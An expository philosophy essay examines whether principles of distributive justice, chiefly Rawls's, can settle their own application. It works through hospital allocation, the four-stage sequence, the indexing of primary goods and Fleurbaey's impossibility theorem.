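# Whether principles of distributive justice can settle their own application

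## What is a principle of distributive justice, and what could it leave open?

Distributive justice is the part of moral and political philosophy that deals with how a society should share benefits and burdens among its members. Its principles are general rules, such as "give everyone the same" or "give priority to the worst off". Philosophers mostly argue about which of these rules is right. A separate question, which comes up even in simple cases, is how much a rule settles once people accept it.

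Suppose a hospital has one course of a drug and three patients who could use it. A woman of seventy is the sickest: she will die within weeks without the drug and might live another year with it. A man of twenty-five is less ill now but would gain the most, perhaps forty years. A woman of fifty has waited longest. The doctors agree to give priority to the worst off, but they cannot choose a patient on that principle alone. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) distinguishes two readings of "worst off". Some people take it to mean those who lack something valuable now, which favours the sickest patient. Others take it to mean those who have had least over a whole life, which favours the youngest, since a man who dies at twenty-five has had the fewest years. The doctors might also count how long each patient has already been ill,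 which would give the woman of fifty a claim. Who is sickest also depends on when the doctors compare them, since a patient with a progressive liver disease may be healthier today than an acutely ill patient but worse off in a year.

Persad and colleagues argue that medicine cannot decide the matter, because there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation. A clinician can estimate how long each patient would live, but acting on the estimate requires a judgement about what matters. The hospital case supports their claim, since the doctors could agree on every prognosis and still disagree about whom to treat.

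### Pattern, measure and domain

A distributive principle has three parts. Its pattern is how shares should be distributed, such as equally or with priority for those at the bottom. Its measure is what people compare when they call one share larger than another, such as income, health or years of life. Its domain is the people, goods, institutions and times to which the principle applies. "Give priority to the worst off" is a pattern with no measure or domain, so doctors can't tell from it alone which patients should come first.

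Even a simple principle of distributive justice can leave open how to compare people's shares and when to compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* takes strict equality of material goods as its example. A society could give everyone an identical bundle of four oranges, six apples and a bicycle, but people who prefer apples would want to trade with people who prefer oranges, and both would be better off for it. So egalitarians usually equalise the value of the bundles instead. This requires an index, which ranks how well off people are by combining their holdings of different goods. Money is the usual index, though an imperfect one. The principle must also specify when people's shares should be equal. Equal wealth at the start of adult life, with freedom to spend or save it afterwards, leads to a very different society from equal income every year. Strict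 equality is therefore a family of principles, and the same is true of the other familiar patterns.

The domain can matter most of all, as it does for John Rawls, the American philosopher whose theory has dominated the modern debate. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) confines his principles to what he calls the basic structure, a society's main political, economic and social institutions. He expressly excludes allocative justice, in which someone divides a fixed stock of goods among needy people he knows, none of whom has a prior claim. Rawls thinks intuitions about such cases may be a poor guide to the design of a society. His best-known principle favours the least advantaged and sounds like the rule in the hospital, but he did not mean it for that setting, so it would be unfair to fault him for not saying which patient to treat. However, a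 legislature designing a whole health service also has to decide who is worst off, and Rawls's exclusion does not obviously cover that case.

### Treating like cases alike

One requirement seems to hold whatever the pattern: treat like cases alike. Philosophers call this formal justice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) traces it to Aristotle, who also gave it a more exact form as a proportion. Let two people have some relevant quality in the amounts X and Y. Their shares, X′ and Y′, are proportionally equal when

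X / Y = X′ / Y′.

If need is the relevant quality, and one person needs twice as much as another, she should get twice as much. To use the equation, people must measure the quality and, if several factors matter, combine them into one figure. The equation also doesn't determine which quality is relevant, so an aristocrat can use noble birth and an egalitarian can use need, and both will satisfy it. The hospital has a further difficulty because nobody can usefully split one course of a drug, so the doctors could divide only the chances of getting it.

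In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues that the precept "treat like cases alike" is "an empty form" until someone fixes which respects count, since any group of people resemble each other in some respects and differ in others. The law does no injustice to a red-haired murderer by treating him like any other murderer, but it would do an injustice to an insane one. An official who applies a law finds the test of likeness in the law itself, but a critic who asks whether that law is just has to look elsewhere. Sometimes the purpose of the law is enough. If a statute exists to relieve poverty, Hart thinks there is little room to dispute that need is what matters. The purpose of medicine gives less help to the doctors, because it includes both rescuing the sickest and saving the most years of life.

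Rawls accepts the same limit. He defines formal justice as the impartial and consistent administration of institutions, whatever their principles, and grants that officials could run a slave or caste society this way. He still values formal justice, partly because people who live under bad rules can at least foresee what officials will demand of them. His definition also requires the authorities to interpret the rule properly, so even consistent administration may involve some judgement.

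### Cakes, trials and bets

If a rule alone cannot determine the just result, perhaps a fair procedure can. Rawls classifies procedures by whether there is an independent standard for the right outcome and whether the procedure is guaranteed to produce that outcome.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake among several people when equal slices are fair. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece. He wants as much as he can get, so he cuts equal slices, assuming he is able to. The right outcome is known beforehand, and the procedure is certain to produce it. A criminal trial also has a right outcome, the conviction of those who committed the offence and nobody else, but no rules of evidence can guarantee it. A court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice.

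Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for a just outcome. An outcome is just because a fair procedure led to it. In Rawls's example of gambling, three players start with £10 each and make a series of voluntary, honest bets, each with an expected gain of zero. However the £30 ends up divided, the result is fair, or at least not unfair. But the players must actually make the bets. Fair bets could have produced any division of the £30, so if that possibility were enough, a thief who took all the money could defend the result by saying he might have won it.

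Rawls wants the distribution of income and wealth to work like a series of fair bets. If a society sets up just institutions and runs them impartially, the resulting shares are just, at least within a certain range. Nobody has to track the changing fortunes of particular people or devise principles to cover every detail of their lives. This greatly reduces the need to judge individual cases, which is the main reason to think that a procedural theory might settle its own application. But the procedure has to be carried out before anyone can know which shares are just, and the officials who run the institutions have to decide what the rules mean in particular cases. If they misread the rules, they spoil the procedure, much as cheating would spoil the bets.

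### Rawls's principles and what they count

Rawls uses the same idea to select the principles themselves. He imagines people choosing them in what he calls the original position. These people want to do as well for themselves as they can, but they do not know their class, their talents, their generation, the particular circumstances of their society or what they want out of life. They do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. Rawls argues that whatever they agree on is fair, because nobody can tailor a principle to his own advantage.

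Nobody has ever met to make this agreement, which seems to conflict with the requirement that a pure procedure actually be carried out. Rawls answers that anyone can enter the original position at any time by arguing for principles under its restrictions. The procedure to be carried out is therefore a piece of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* treats the agreement as a way to work out what people's existing convictions commit them to, rather than as a contract that creates new obligations. The likeness to gambling is only partial, because no argument can replace bets that nobody placed, while people can check an argument that somebody else went through.

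Rawls holds that the people in this position would choose two principles. The first gives everyone an equal right to the fullest system of basic liberties that all can enjoy together. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, once the society has saved a just amount for later generations. The requirement about the least advantaged is called the difference principle. Basic liberties have strict priority over fair opportunity, which has strict priority over the difference principle, so a government may not restrict basic liberties to raise incomes, even those of the poorest.

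Rawls identifies the least advantaged by comparing people's expectations of primary goods, which are rights, liberties, opportunities, powers of office, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. He first presented these as things that a rational person wants whatever else he wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* recounts that critics described ways of life in which some of these goods are useless, and that Rawls came to redefine them as what people need as free and equal citizens. The list therefore now rests on a moral ideal of the citizen. It does not include health, which Rawls classes as a natural good because institutions influence it but do not directly control it, so his measure does not register the difference in health between the three patients.

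### Leaving facts out and assuming false ones

A theory built on people who know so little about themselves can be criticised as too abstract to guide anyone. The philosopher O'Neill (1989), in *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries*, thinks this criticism confuses abstraction with idealisation. Abstraction leaves facts out. An argument that does not mention sex does not depend on anyone's sex, so it holds for both men and women. Idealisation falsely assumes that people have certain properties, such as complete information or full independence of one another, and an argument that depends on those properties does not apply to people who lack them.

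Keeping people in the original position ignorant of their class is abstraction. O'Neill finds idealisation elsewhere in Rawls's theory. Rawls needs a reason for the parties to care about later generations, and suggests that they may think of themselves as heads of families. This assumes there is a just form of family in which one member can speak for the others, and so hides the question of justice between men and women at home. Another example is strict compliance, the parties' assumption that everyone will comply fully with the principles they choose. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* notes that no actual society can be perfectly just.

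Defenders of first-come, first-served in hospitals have also idealised by calling the queue a natural lottery. Persad and colleagues reply that well-off patients hear about a treatment sooner, travel faster and can queue without worrying about work or child care. A real lottery abstracts from these advantages, but defending the queue as a lottery falsely assumes that patients have equal access to it.

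Favara argues in *Abstraction and Idealization* that political theorists should give up the distinction as worthless and counterproductive. It still seems worth keeping for the question of application, because the two faults need different repairs. If a principle leaves out a relevant fact, whoever applies it may be able to bring the fact back in. If the argument for a principle rests on a falsehood, applying the principle carefully won't help, and the false premise must be removed.

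### Three tasks and three possible answers

A formal specification states a principle in general terms, before anyone knows the society, goods or cases it will apply to. A contextual judgement is a decision that the principle as stated does not dictate, made by someone who knows the particular circumstances. The doctors must do three things to get from "give priority to the worst off" to a decision about the drug.

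Identification means saying what counts as the good, such as present health, years of life, or freedom from pain. Weighting means saying how much each good or claim counts against the others. The American transplant network's points systems, as Persad and colleagues described them in 2009, used the same considerations that distinguish the three patients but weighted them differently by organ. Waiting time counted most for kidneys, while severity of illness counted heavily for hearts. Application means saying what the principle requires in a given case. Suppose the hospital has decided that the sickest patient is the one with the shortest expected survival without the drug. One patient now comes second on that test only because another hospital has put her on a temporary treatment, which ends on Friday. The doctors still have to decide whether to judge her by her condition today or her condition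 on Saturday.

Rawls does not claim that his theory settles all this by itself. He calls his principles and priority rules incomplete, expects them to fail in more complicated cases, and admits that weighing primary goods for the least advantaged relies partly on intuitive estimates. A good enough theory might still settle it all, and Rawls's strict order of priority shows the appeal of that idea, since someone who puts liberty before income never has to ask how much income a liberty is worth.

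The theory may instead settle these matters in later stages of its own. Rawls describes a four-stage sequence that runs from the original position through a constitution and legislation to particular cases, with more facts available at each stage. If this sequence works, the principles leave these matters open only temporarily.

O'Neill argues that applying a principle takes judgement, which no principle can supply. "Principles never determine their own applications," she writes, and she means the principles of particular cultures as much as universal ones. Turning to the meanings a society already attaches to its goods, as Michael Walzer does, would therefore not help. Adding a rule for applying the principle would not help either, since somebody would have to apply that rule too. Principles can still rule out a good deal. Starting from a ban on coercion and deception, O'Neill arrives at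 a test of whether the people living under an actual arrangement could have refused or renegotiated it. But someone still has to find out whether a poor woman with children to feed could really have refused.

Rawls's later stages and O'Neill's judgement both leave the decision to people who know the facts. The disagreement is over whether the principles and the facts would then lead any competent legislator or judge to the same result. If they would, the theory settles the decision, however late it is made. If well-informed people who accept the same principles can reasonably reach different results, they are drawing on something that the principles do not contain. The doctors disagreed with one another even though they had every prognosis in front of them, but they had accepted only a pattern, whereas Rawls's theory also has a measure, a domain and an order of priority.

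## How much does Rawls's theory leave to later judgement?

Rawls gets from his principles to laws and verdicts through a four-stage sequence, an idea suggested to him by the history of the United States Constitution. The original position comes first, followed by three stages with a narrower question to decide at each. According to *The four-stage sequence* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, he needs these later stages because the principles alone are not determinate enough to yield recommendations for a specific society.

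The stages are points of view that anyone can adopt when thinking about a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* calls them a thought experiment, which provides a test of correctness rather than a description of how real legislators behave. A law passes the test if rational legislators would enact it under a just constitution while honestly trying to follow the principles. To decide whether a new tax is just, a voter therefore has to work out whether such legislators would enact it in her country.

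### The four stages

The stages differ mainly in how much people know when they choose. Rawls calls the limits on their knowledge the "veil of ignorance". These limits are strictest in the original position, where people choose the two principles knowing only general facts.

The parties then become delegates to a constitutional convention. They learn about their society's resources, level of economic development and political culture, but they still do not know their own class, talents or aims. The principle of equal basic liberties is their main standard. They must write liberties such as freedom of conscience and the vote into the constitution, and then choose, from the just constitutions, the one most likely to lead to just laws. Rawls thinks no constitution can guarantee just laws, so even the best political system is a case of imperfect procedural justice, like a criminal trial. The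 delegates therefore have to estimate how politicians and voters would behave under each design.

At the legislative stage, people know all the general economic and social facts but still know nothing about their own position. The difference principle and fair equality of opportunity now apply, within the limits set by the constitution. Rawls lets people move back and forth between the constitutional convention and the legislature because they cannot judge a constitution without considering the laws it would produce.

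In the last stage, judges and administrators apply the rules to particular cases, and citizens follow them. Everyone now has access to all the facts. Rawls sees no danger in this, since the veil kept people from choosing rules that favoured themselves, and they have already chosen the rules.

People have less leeway at each stage than at the one before. Rawls says in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981) that delegates have far less than the people who chose the principles, and that legislators have less still, because their laws must fit both the constitution and the principles.

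### Why the difference principle waits

Rawls keeps the difference principle out of the constitution, even though the delegates writing it have already accepted the principle. One reason is that it is hard to tell whether a government is following it. If a government bans a church, everyone can see that it has violated a basic liberty. Judging whether its tax policy does as much as possible for the poorest requires disputed economic theories and usually more information than anyone has. Often people can say only that an economic law is not clearly unjust.

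Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, a late restatement of the theory, adds that settling the basic liberties is more urgent and that people are more likely to agree about them. He would have the constitution guarantee a minimum income that covers basic needs, but not the more demanding difference principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, courts therefore could not use the difference principle to overrule a legislature's economic policy. In the 1981 lecture, Rawls also says that the history of successful constitutions suggests that distributive principles generally make poor constitutional rules.

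Rawls leaves questions to later judgement only partly because facts are missing. He lets the legislature decide whether private owners or society should own the means of production, and says the answer depends on a country's traditions, institutions and circumstances. He adds that even if a philosopher could derive a right to private or social ownership from first principles, the argument would be very unlikely to persuade the other side. He leaves the question open partly because he wants a theory that people with different views can share, and that reason would remain even if we knew more about the economy.

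### Free speech and a fair trial

The basic liberties should be the easier part of the theory to apply, but they can conflict with each other. Rawls says that delegates or legislators may have to balance free speech against the right to a fair trial, though he does not work the example out. Suppose a newspaper learns that a police officer awaiting trial for killing a prisoner has confessed. If it publishes the story, jurors may read it, and the court may later rule the confession inadmissible.

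The original position settles part of the matter. Rawls's list of basic liberties includes both press freedom, under freedom of thought and the political liberties, and the right to a fair trial, under the rule of law. A government may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of another basic liberty. It therefore may not suppress the story because it would hurt police recruitment, or hold an unfair trial because a fair one costs too much. But this priority rule ranks basic liberties above other goods, so it does not help when two basic liberties conflict.

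In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls suggested two ways to adjust conflicting liberties. One was to make the whole system of liberty as extensive as possible, and the other was to ask which system a representative equal citizen would rationally prefer. H. L. A. Hart objected in a 1973 review that the first works only in the simplest cases and that the second does not describe the citizen's interests clearly enough to be a test. In his lecture Rawls conceded that he had given no satisfactory criterion for the later stages and tried to supply one.

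The new criterion requires a "fully adequate scheme" of liberties and does not maximise anything. Such a scheme gives all citizens the conditions they need to develop and use two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, which they use to judge their society's institutions. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth doing in life. A liberty is more significant the more essential it is to using these powers or protecting their use. Rawls also says each basic liberty has a central range that the law must protect. The law may regulate when, where and how people speak, but it may not restrict the political views they express. Libel of a private person gets no special protection because it contributes nothing to public judgement of institutions. Advocating revolution gets full protection unless it becomes incitement to imminent violence.

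At the convention, this criterion would give the newspaper a strong claim, because citizens need to know about killings in police custody to judge their institutions. The officer has a strong claim too, since none of the other liberties would be secure without fair trials, so the delegates would have to guarantee both.

The legislators could then forbid newspapers to publish confessions before the verdict, or leave the press alone and let courts move the trial or isolate the jury. A ban that ends with the verdict looks like a regulation of timing, which Rawls allows. But it also singles out stories by their content, and if an election falls before the verdict, voters will not have the information when they need it. Legislators who accept the criterion could disagree about whether such a ban regulates free speech or restricts it.

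Suppose legislators pass a law that lets a judge postpone any news report posing a serious risk to a fair trial. A judge knows that the trial is five weeks away, the town is small and its mayoral election is in three weeks. She still has to decide whether the risk is serious enough. She might postpone the report while another judge with the same facts allows it, without either of them misunderstanding Rawls's principles or the law.

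The criterion helps the judge by excluding some reasons altogether and identifying what matters in the rest, but it does not determine her verdict. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls had already denied that he was offering a precise criterion for restricting liberties and accepted that people must rely to some extent on their "sense of balance and judgment". The lecture gives them better guidance, but they still need to use judgement. Rawls advises there that the list of basic liberties be kept short, because a long list would bring back the unguided balancing he wanted to avoid. Even a list of only two liberties would require some balancing, as the newspaper case shows.

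### Who are the least advantaged?

To apply the difference principle, legislators first have to know whose prospects to improve. Rawls describes the least advantaged as people who have had bad luck of all three main kinds: in the family and class they were born into, in their natural talents, and in what happens to them during their lives. For practical purposes he identifies them by income and wealth, assuming that people with more authority and responsibility are generally better off in other ways.

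Rawls offers two ways to define the least advantaged group. Legislators could choose a social position, such as that of the unskilled worker, and count everyone with about that income and wealth or less. Or they could count everyone with less than half the median, which usefully draws attention to the distance between the poorest and the average citizen. Rawls accepts either method and says that any procedure is bound to be "somewhat ad hoc". He thinks philosophers may appeal to practical considerations at this point, since their arguments cannot make ever finer distinctions. He also assumes that people in the original position know about this difficulty when they choose the difference principle.

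The choice of method could matter more than this suggests. Suppose the median income is £30,000 and an unskilled worker earns £18,000. The least advantaged are everyone with £18,000 or less by the first method, and everyone with less than £15,000 by the second. A reform of benefits would give people with incomes from £15,000 to £18,000 an extra £1,000 a year, and people with less than £15,000 would lose £500 a year. If there are twice as many people in the higher band as below it, the least advantaged gain £500 on average by the first method and lose £500 by the second. Two legislators who agree on every figure and on the difference principle could still disagree about whether the reform helps the least advantaged, because they use different methods to identify them.

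### Sen's objection and the flexible index

Both methods also treat people with the same income as equally well off. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Suppose two women earn the same salary, but one of them cannot walk and spends a third of hers on getting to work. She has fewer opportunities than the other woman. As Rawls reports the objection, Sen thinks comparisons should rest at least partly on basic capabilities, such as being able to dress and feed oneself, move about unassisted, hold a job and take part in public life. Sen also argues that people's needs differ so much that any index of primary goods will be too inflexible to be fair.

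In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls avoids the problem by assuming that everyone's physical needs and psychological capacities are "within the normal range", so that questions of health care do not arise. He worries that these questions may lead beyond the theory of justice, and that hard cases may distract people by arousing pity and anxiety. He also thinks the first task is to find fair terms for people who take a full part in society, since a principle that failed for them would fail in general. This order of work is reasonable, but the assumption that nobody is seriously ill is false, which makes it an idealisation in O'Neill's sense.

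In *Justice as Fairness* Rawls relaxes the assumption. He first points out that he chose the primary goods with two capabilities in mind, the moral powers, so the index does not ignore what people can do. He then treats differences in capabilities above the minimum needed for normal social cooperation separately from illnesses and accidents that temporarily put people below it.

Rawls does not adjust the index for differences between people above the minimum. For example, some people are more impartial and imaginative than others, and so are more likely to become judges and to earn more. Rawls thinks society owes everyone education and a fair chance at such positions, and that the resulting differences are just if the institutions are just.

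Below the minimum, Rawls relies on the flexibility of the index. The parties in the original position specify it only in outline, so legislators can fill in the details once they know how common various illnesses are and what treatment costs. Income and wealth include government services, such as health care, as well as private money. The index also measures what people in a given social position can expect over a whole life. Two people can therefore have the same expectations at the start, even if one later becomes ill and receives far more treatment than the other.

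Legislators can then fund care for the least advantaged up to the point where more spending on it would lower that group's overall expectations. They must also leave enough money for schools, investment, pensions and defence. Rawls asks them to weigh these claims as one person would if they were going to live through every phase of life. Treatment that returns people to their normal lives is urgent, whereas cosmetic medicine is usually not a need. For these decisions, he says, "we have at best only guidelines for deliberation".

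Legislators cannot apply the stopping point without making a judgement of their own. Rawls counts health care at its estimated cost. If legislators take £100 from the income of the least advantaged and spend it on their health care, an index that counts both at cost does not change, however much or little good the treatment does. To find out whether the least advantaged are better off, legislators have to decide how much the treatment is worth to those people compared with the lost income. Sen's charge of inflexibility is much weaker against an index that legislators can adjust in this way. But the index is flexible only because it is unfinished, and legislators who finish it do some of the identification and weighting themselves.

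The reply also does not clearly cover the woman who cannot walk. She has a job, so she may be above the minimum, in which case the index makes no adjustment for her. If she is below it, that is not temporary. Rawls sets aside people whose disabilities are so grave that they can never cooperate normally. He says we obviously have duties to them, but he does not know how far his theory can extend to their case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he accepted part of the criticism that Sen and the philosophers Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum made on behalf of disabled people, and agreed that using the same index for people with serious disabilities would be unfair. He said their care should come under fair equality of opportunity and further principles that he did not specify. A legislature that wanted to help such people would therefore have to work out part of the theory for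 itself.

### When several laws are equally just

Rawls says that his test for just laws is "often indeterminate". Legislators who follow the principles might choose any of several economic policies, and he says that justice is then indeterminate too. Every policy within the permitted range is equally just, and whichever one the legislature enacts by constitutional means is the just policy for that society. He calls this quasi-pure procedural justice. As with a series of fair bets, the procedure must actually be carried out, so the legislature must pass the law, but here the principles rule out some outcomes in advance. Rawls does not consider the indeterminacy a defect. He would be satisfied if his theory defined the range more in line with people's considered convictions than its rivals do, and identified the graver injustices more sharply.

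This indeterminacy is compatible with Rawls's claim that pure procedural justice lets people ignore "the endless variety of circumstances" in individual lives. That claim is about what particular people end up with under just institutions, whereas the indeterminacy is about which institutions to have. Suppose a parliament sets inheritance tax at 40 per cent, and one family's business then thrives while another's fails. If the institutions are just and both families kept to the rules, nobody needs to ask whether the gap between them is just. But the parliament did have to choose 40 per cent rather than 35, and the principles may not have settled that choice.

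The parliament must also keep adjusting the system after choosing it. Rawls compares the rules that keep a society fair over time to the draft in professional basketball, where the weakest teams get first choice of the new players. Without the draft, a league could become lopsided even if every game were fair. Likewise, many fair transactions can gradually concentrate wealth in a few hands, so a society needs taxes and inheritance laws to prevent this. Adjusting these rules still requires far fewer decisions than judging every transaction would.

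This simplification limits the objections people can make to an institution. They can object only from a general position, such as that of an equal citizen or a member of the lowest income group. Rawls gives the example of workers in an industry that cannot survive free trade. If free trade is better for the least advantaged, it is justified despite the workers' losses, though he would allow measures to ease them.

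None of this yet answers O'Neill's claim that applying a principle takes judgement the principle cannot supply. The answer depends on why well-informed legislators would disagree. Rawls expects them to disagree often, even when they are rational and impartial, and he gives two explanations. One is that the evidence is sometimes unclear, as when nobody can tell how a tax would affect employment. Better evidence could settle such a dispute, so the dispute does not show that anything is missing from the principles.

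The other explanation is that the principles themselves may leave a range of options open. Rawls gives two examples. His principle of just savings rules out saving far too much or far too little for later generations, but does not set a rate. And the difference principle does not fix how much weight self-respect should have in the index, so legislators have to decide this by considering their own society and what its least favoured members could rationally want. In these cases, two legislators could have all the facts, accept all the principles and still reach different conclusions. That concedes O'Neill's point, but the principles still set important limits. Legislators may not, for instance, ignore self-respect or take away anyone's vote to raise incomes.

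In Rawls's account, each legislator votes for the policy she thinks fits the principles best, and he compares the legislators to experts who pool their opinions to reach the best estimate. This conflicts with a defence that might be offered for him, that he has conceded very little because every option in the range is just, so a vote can choose one without any further judgement about justice. Rawls himself warns against relying too heavily on the comparison with experts, because legislators influence one another in discussion and so their votes are not independent. The comparison also assumes that there is a fact to estimate, as there is when experts estimate what a tax will do to employment. If the principles do not fix the weight of self-respect, they contain no correct figure for the legislators to estimate.

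A vote also cannot settle which laws fall within the range. Rawls requires that the law be, as far as anyone can tell, one that rational legislators could reasonably favour while trying to follow the principles. He calls the majority's decision "practically authoritative, though not definitive". Citizens should normally obey the law, but they do not have to agree that it is just. The majority therefore cannot make a law reasonable simply by voting for it. Suppose a parliament raises the incomes of the poorest by £20 a week but makes them queue for the money in the town square. Some citizens think the extra income outweighs the embarrassment. Others think the policy is so humiliating that no reasonable legislator could support it. To decide who is right, people would have to know what being seen in such a queue means in that society, and how much humiliation £20 a week can make up for.

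## Can a formula decide how different goods weigh against one another?

The difference principle tells legislators to make the least advantaged as well off as possible. When a policy gives those people more of one good and less of another, legislators cannot follow the principle without knowing how much each good counts. Suppose a parliament is debating a policy that gives the poorest £20 more a week but makes them queue for it in public, which may lower their self-respect. An index that combined income and self-respect into one ranking could end the argument.

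### Rawls's simplifications and Arrow's objection

Rawls thinks the problem is smaller than it looks. Basic liberties are equal for everyone, and fair opportunity comes before the difference principle, so nobody has to weigh either against income. That leaves the goods people hold in different amounts, mainly income, wealth and the powers of office. Legislators also need weights only for the least advantaged, because better-off people often have more of all these goods. To find the weights, legislators should take the standpoint of a representative member of the worst-off group and ask which combination of goods that person would rationally prefer.

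The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, thinks this last suggestion is vague and seems to involve a kind of averaging. Suppose half of the worst-off group would give up a fifth of their pay for a say in how their workplace is run, and the other half would give up nothing. A representative with the average preference would give up a tenth, which nobody in the group prefers. The suggestion may also be circular. Suppose some people have very low pay and a little authority, while others have slightly better pay and no authority. Legislators need the weights to decide who belongs to the worst-off group, but they must identify that group to find the weights. Rawls avoids this circle by identifying the group by income and wealth alone, which gives authority no weight at that step.

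The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a more basic objection in his review of Rawls's book, *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). Most economists of the time thought that a person's choices show which of two bundles of goods she prefers, but not how much satisfaction she gets from either, let alone whether she gets more than someone else. Primary goods seemed to avoid this difficulty. In Arrow's example, one man is content with water and soy flour, while another is desperate without plovers' eggs and rare old claret. Rawls counts them as equally well off if they have the same income, regardless of how satisfied they are.

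Arrow replies that this works only if there is a single primary good. Once there are two, somebody has to set a rate of exchange between them, and he thinks this is in principle as hard as comparing people's satisfaction. He describes a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as anyone else. It would be odd to call him the equal of a healthy man with the same income. Rawls could add health to his list, but legislators would then have to decide how much income an improvement in health is worth, and people disagree about that. Arrow adds that if Rawls could reduce everything to one good, utilitarians could use the same method to add up welfare. He grants that Rawls would still need less information than utilitarians do, because finding the worst-off person requires only ranking people, while adding up welfare requires a common unit.

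Rawls later proposed adding leisure, rather than health, to the list of primary goods, so that people who choose not to work are credited with a larger share. In *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, the philosopher Richard Arneson illustrates the problem this addresses with Alfred Doolittle, who calls himself one of the undeserving poor in Shaw's play *Pygmalion*. A talented and charming man may prefer free time to money and live well on very little, but an income test puts him in the same group as people who can barely find work. Counting leisure distinguishes him from them, but it also requires legislators to weigh leisure against income.

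In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979), the philosopher Allan Gibbard argues that Rawls gives no adequate directions for constructing an index, and offers a version of the difference principle that does without one. It relies instead on a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. For example, the ordering might place a job with good pay and short hours above one with bad pay and long hours, but leave a job with good pay and long hours unranked against one with bad pay and short hours. The drawback is that legislators often have to choose between options that such an ordering leaves unranked.

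### Fixed weights and personal weights

Fleurbaey reports a dilemma that Arneson posed for Rawls in 1990. If the index gives each good the same weight for everyone, people with unusual preferences can complain that the government is judging their situation by someone else's idea of a good life. This would be a kind of perfectionism, the view that the state should favour some ways of living as better than others. If the weights follow each person's own preferences, the index seems to measure how satisfied people are, which turns a theory about resources into one about welfare.

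Suppose Anna cares mostly about money and Ben mostly about free time. Let x be a person's monthly income in thousands of pounds and y the number of free hours a day. A utility function gives a higher number to a bundle the person prefers. Anna's is

u = 4x + y,

so she values an extra £1,000 a month as much as four extra free hours a day. Ben's is

v = x + 4y,

so he values one extra free hour a day as much as £4,000 a month.

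Suppose the government uses a fixed index that counts £1,000 and one hour equally. Under one set of institutions, Anna has £5,000 and one hour, and Ben has £1,000 and five hours. Each scores 6 on the index. Under another set, each has £3,500 and 3.5 hours, and scores 7. A difference principle that uses this index favours the second arrangement, although Anna and Ben both prefer the first. By their own utility functions, each falls from 21 to 17.5.

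Louis Kaplow (2007), in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?*, argues that the same problem arises whenever a theory measures people's situations by several kinds of means, such as income and leisure. Departing from what the theory recommends can generally make everyone better off. Kaplow thinks this should trouble people who value freedom, autonomy or consent as well as those who value welfare. Anna and Ben would both consent to the first arrangement, so it is hard to see on whose behalf the government would refuse it.

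Measuring welfare has its own difficulties. Arrow points out that someone who gets little pleasure from anything may well be the worst-off person. A government that maximised the welfare of the worst off would design its policy around him, even though extra income gives him hardly any satisfaction.

In a passage that Fleurbaey quotes, the economist John Roemer says that an index might agree with each person's own ranking of bundles of goods without being a measure of welfare. Roemer gave no example, but Fleurbaey's paper supplies one.

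### Fleurbaey's theorem

In Fleurbaey's model, a person's situation is a pair (a, u), where a is a bundle of goods and u is a utility function, and the index ranks these pairs. The statement (a, u) ≻ (b, v) means that someone with bundle a and utility function u is better off than someone with bundle b and utility function v, and ~ means they are equally well off. Fleurbaey asks what follows if the index must meet certain conditions, or axioms. The model does not assume that a higher utility number makes one person better off than another.

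Weak Pareto, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires the index to respect a person's own preferences when it compares two situations of hers:

if u(a) > u(b), then (a, u) ≻ (b, u).

Pareto Indifference covers the case where she has no preference:

if u(a) = u(b), then (a, u) ~ (b, u).

Independence of Irrelevant Utilities lets the index use the utility number a person gets from the bundle she has, but not the numbers she would get from other bundles. Fleurbaey shows that it amounts to this:

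if u(a) = u′(a), then (a, u) ~ (a, u′).

Ordinal Non-Comparability lets the index use the order in which a person ranks bundles, but not the size of the numbers. Adding 12 to all of Anna's numbers does not change her preferences, so it must not change how well off she is:

if u and u′ rank all bundles in the same order, then (a, u) ~ (a, u′).

The last two axioms come from splitting a condition in Arrow's theorem about combining individual preferences into a social ranking. Fleurbaey applies them directly to the comparison of two people's situations, which makes the proof much simpler.

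He proves that no index can satisfy Weak Pareto, Independence and Ordinal Non-Comparability together. If Pareto Indifference replaces Weak Pareto, an index exists, but it is useless because it ranks everyone who has anything at all as equally well off.

The quickest proof uses a step from a later theorem in the same paper. Anna gets 21 from the bundle (5,1), and Ben gets 9. Subtract 12 from all of Anna's numbers. Her order of preference is the same as before, so by Ordinal Non-Comparability she is exactly as well off as before. But her number for (5,1) is now 9, the same as Ben's, so by Independence she and Ben are equally well off with that bundle. The same reasoning works for every other bundle, including (1,5), so the two axioms force the index to ignore people's preferences. Weak Pareto does not allow this, because Anna prefers (5,1) to (1,5) and Ben prefers (1,5) to (5,1). Putting these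 results together gives

((5,1), u) ≻ ((1,5), u) ~ ((1,5), v) ≻ ((5,1), v) ~ ((5,1), u).

Anna with (5,1) would have to be better off than Anna with (5,1), which is impossible.

Pareto Indifference leads to universal equality for a similar reason. Someone who values £1,000 and one free hour equally is indifferent between (10,10), meaning £10,000 and ten free hours, and (20,0). Someone who values an hour nineteen times as much as £1,000 is indifferent between (1,1) and (20,0). Since the index does not depend on whose preferences these are, (10,10) and (1,1) both tie with (20,0) and therefore with each other.

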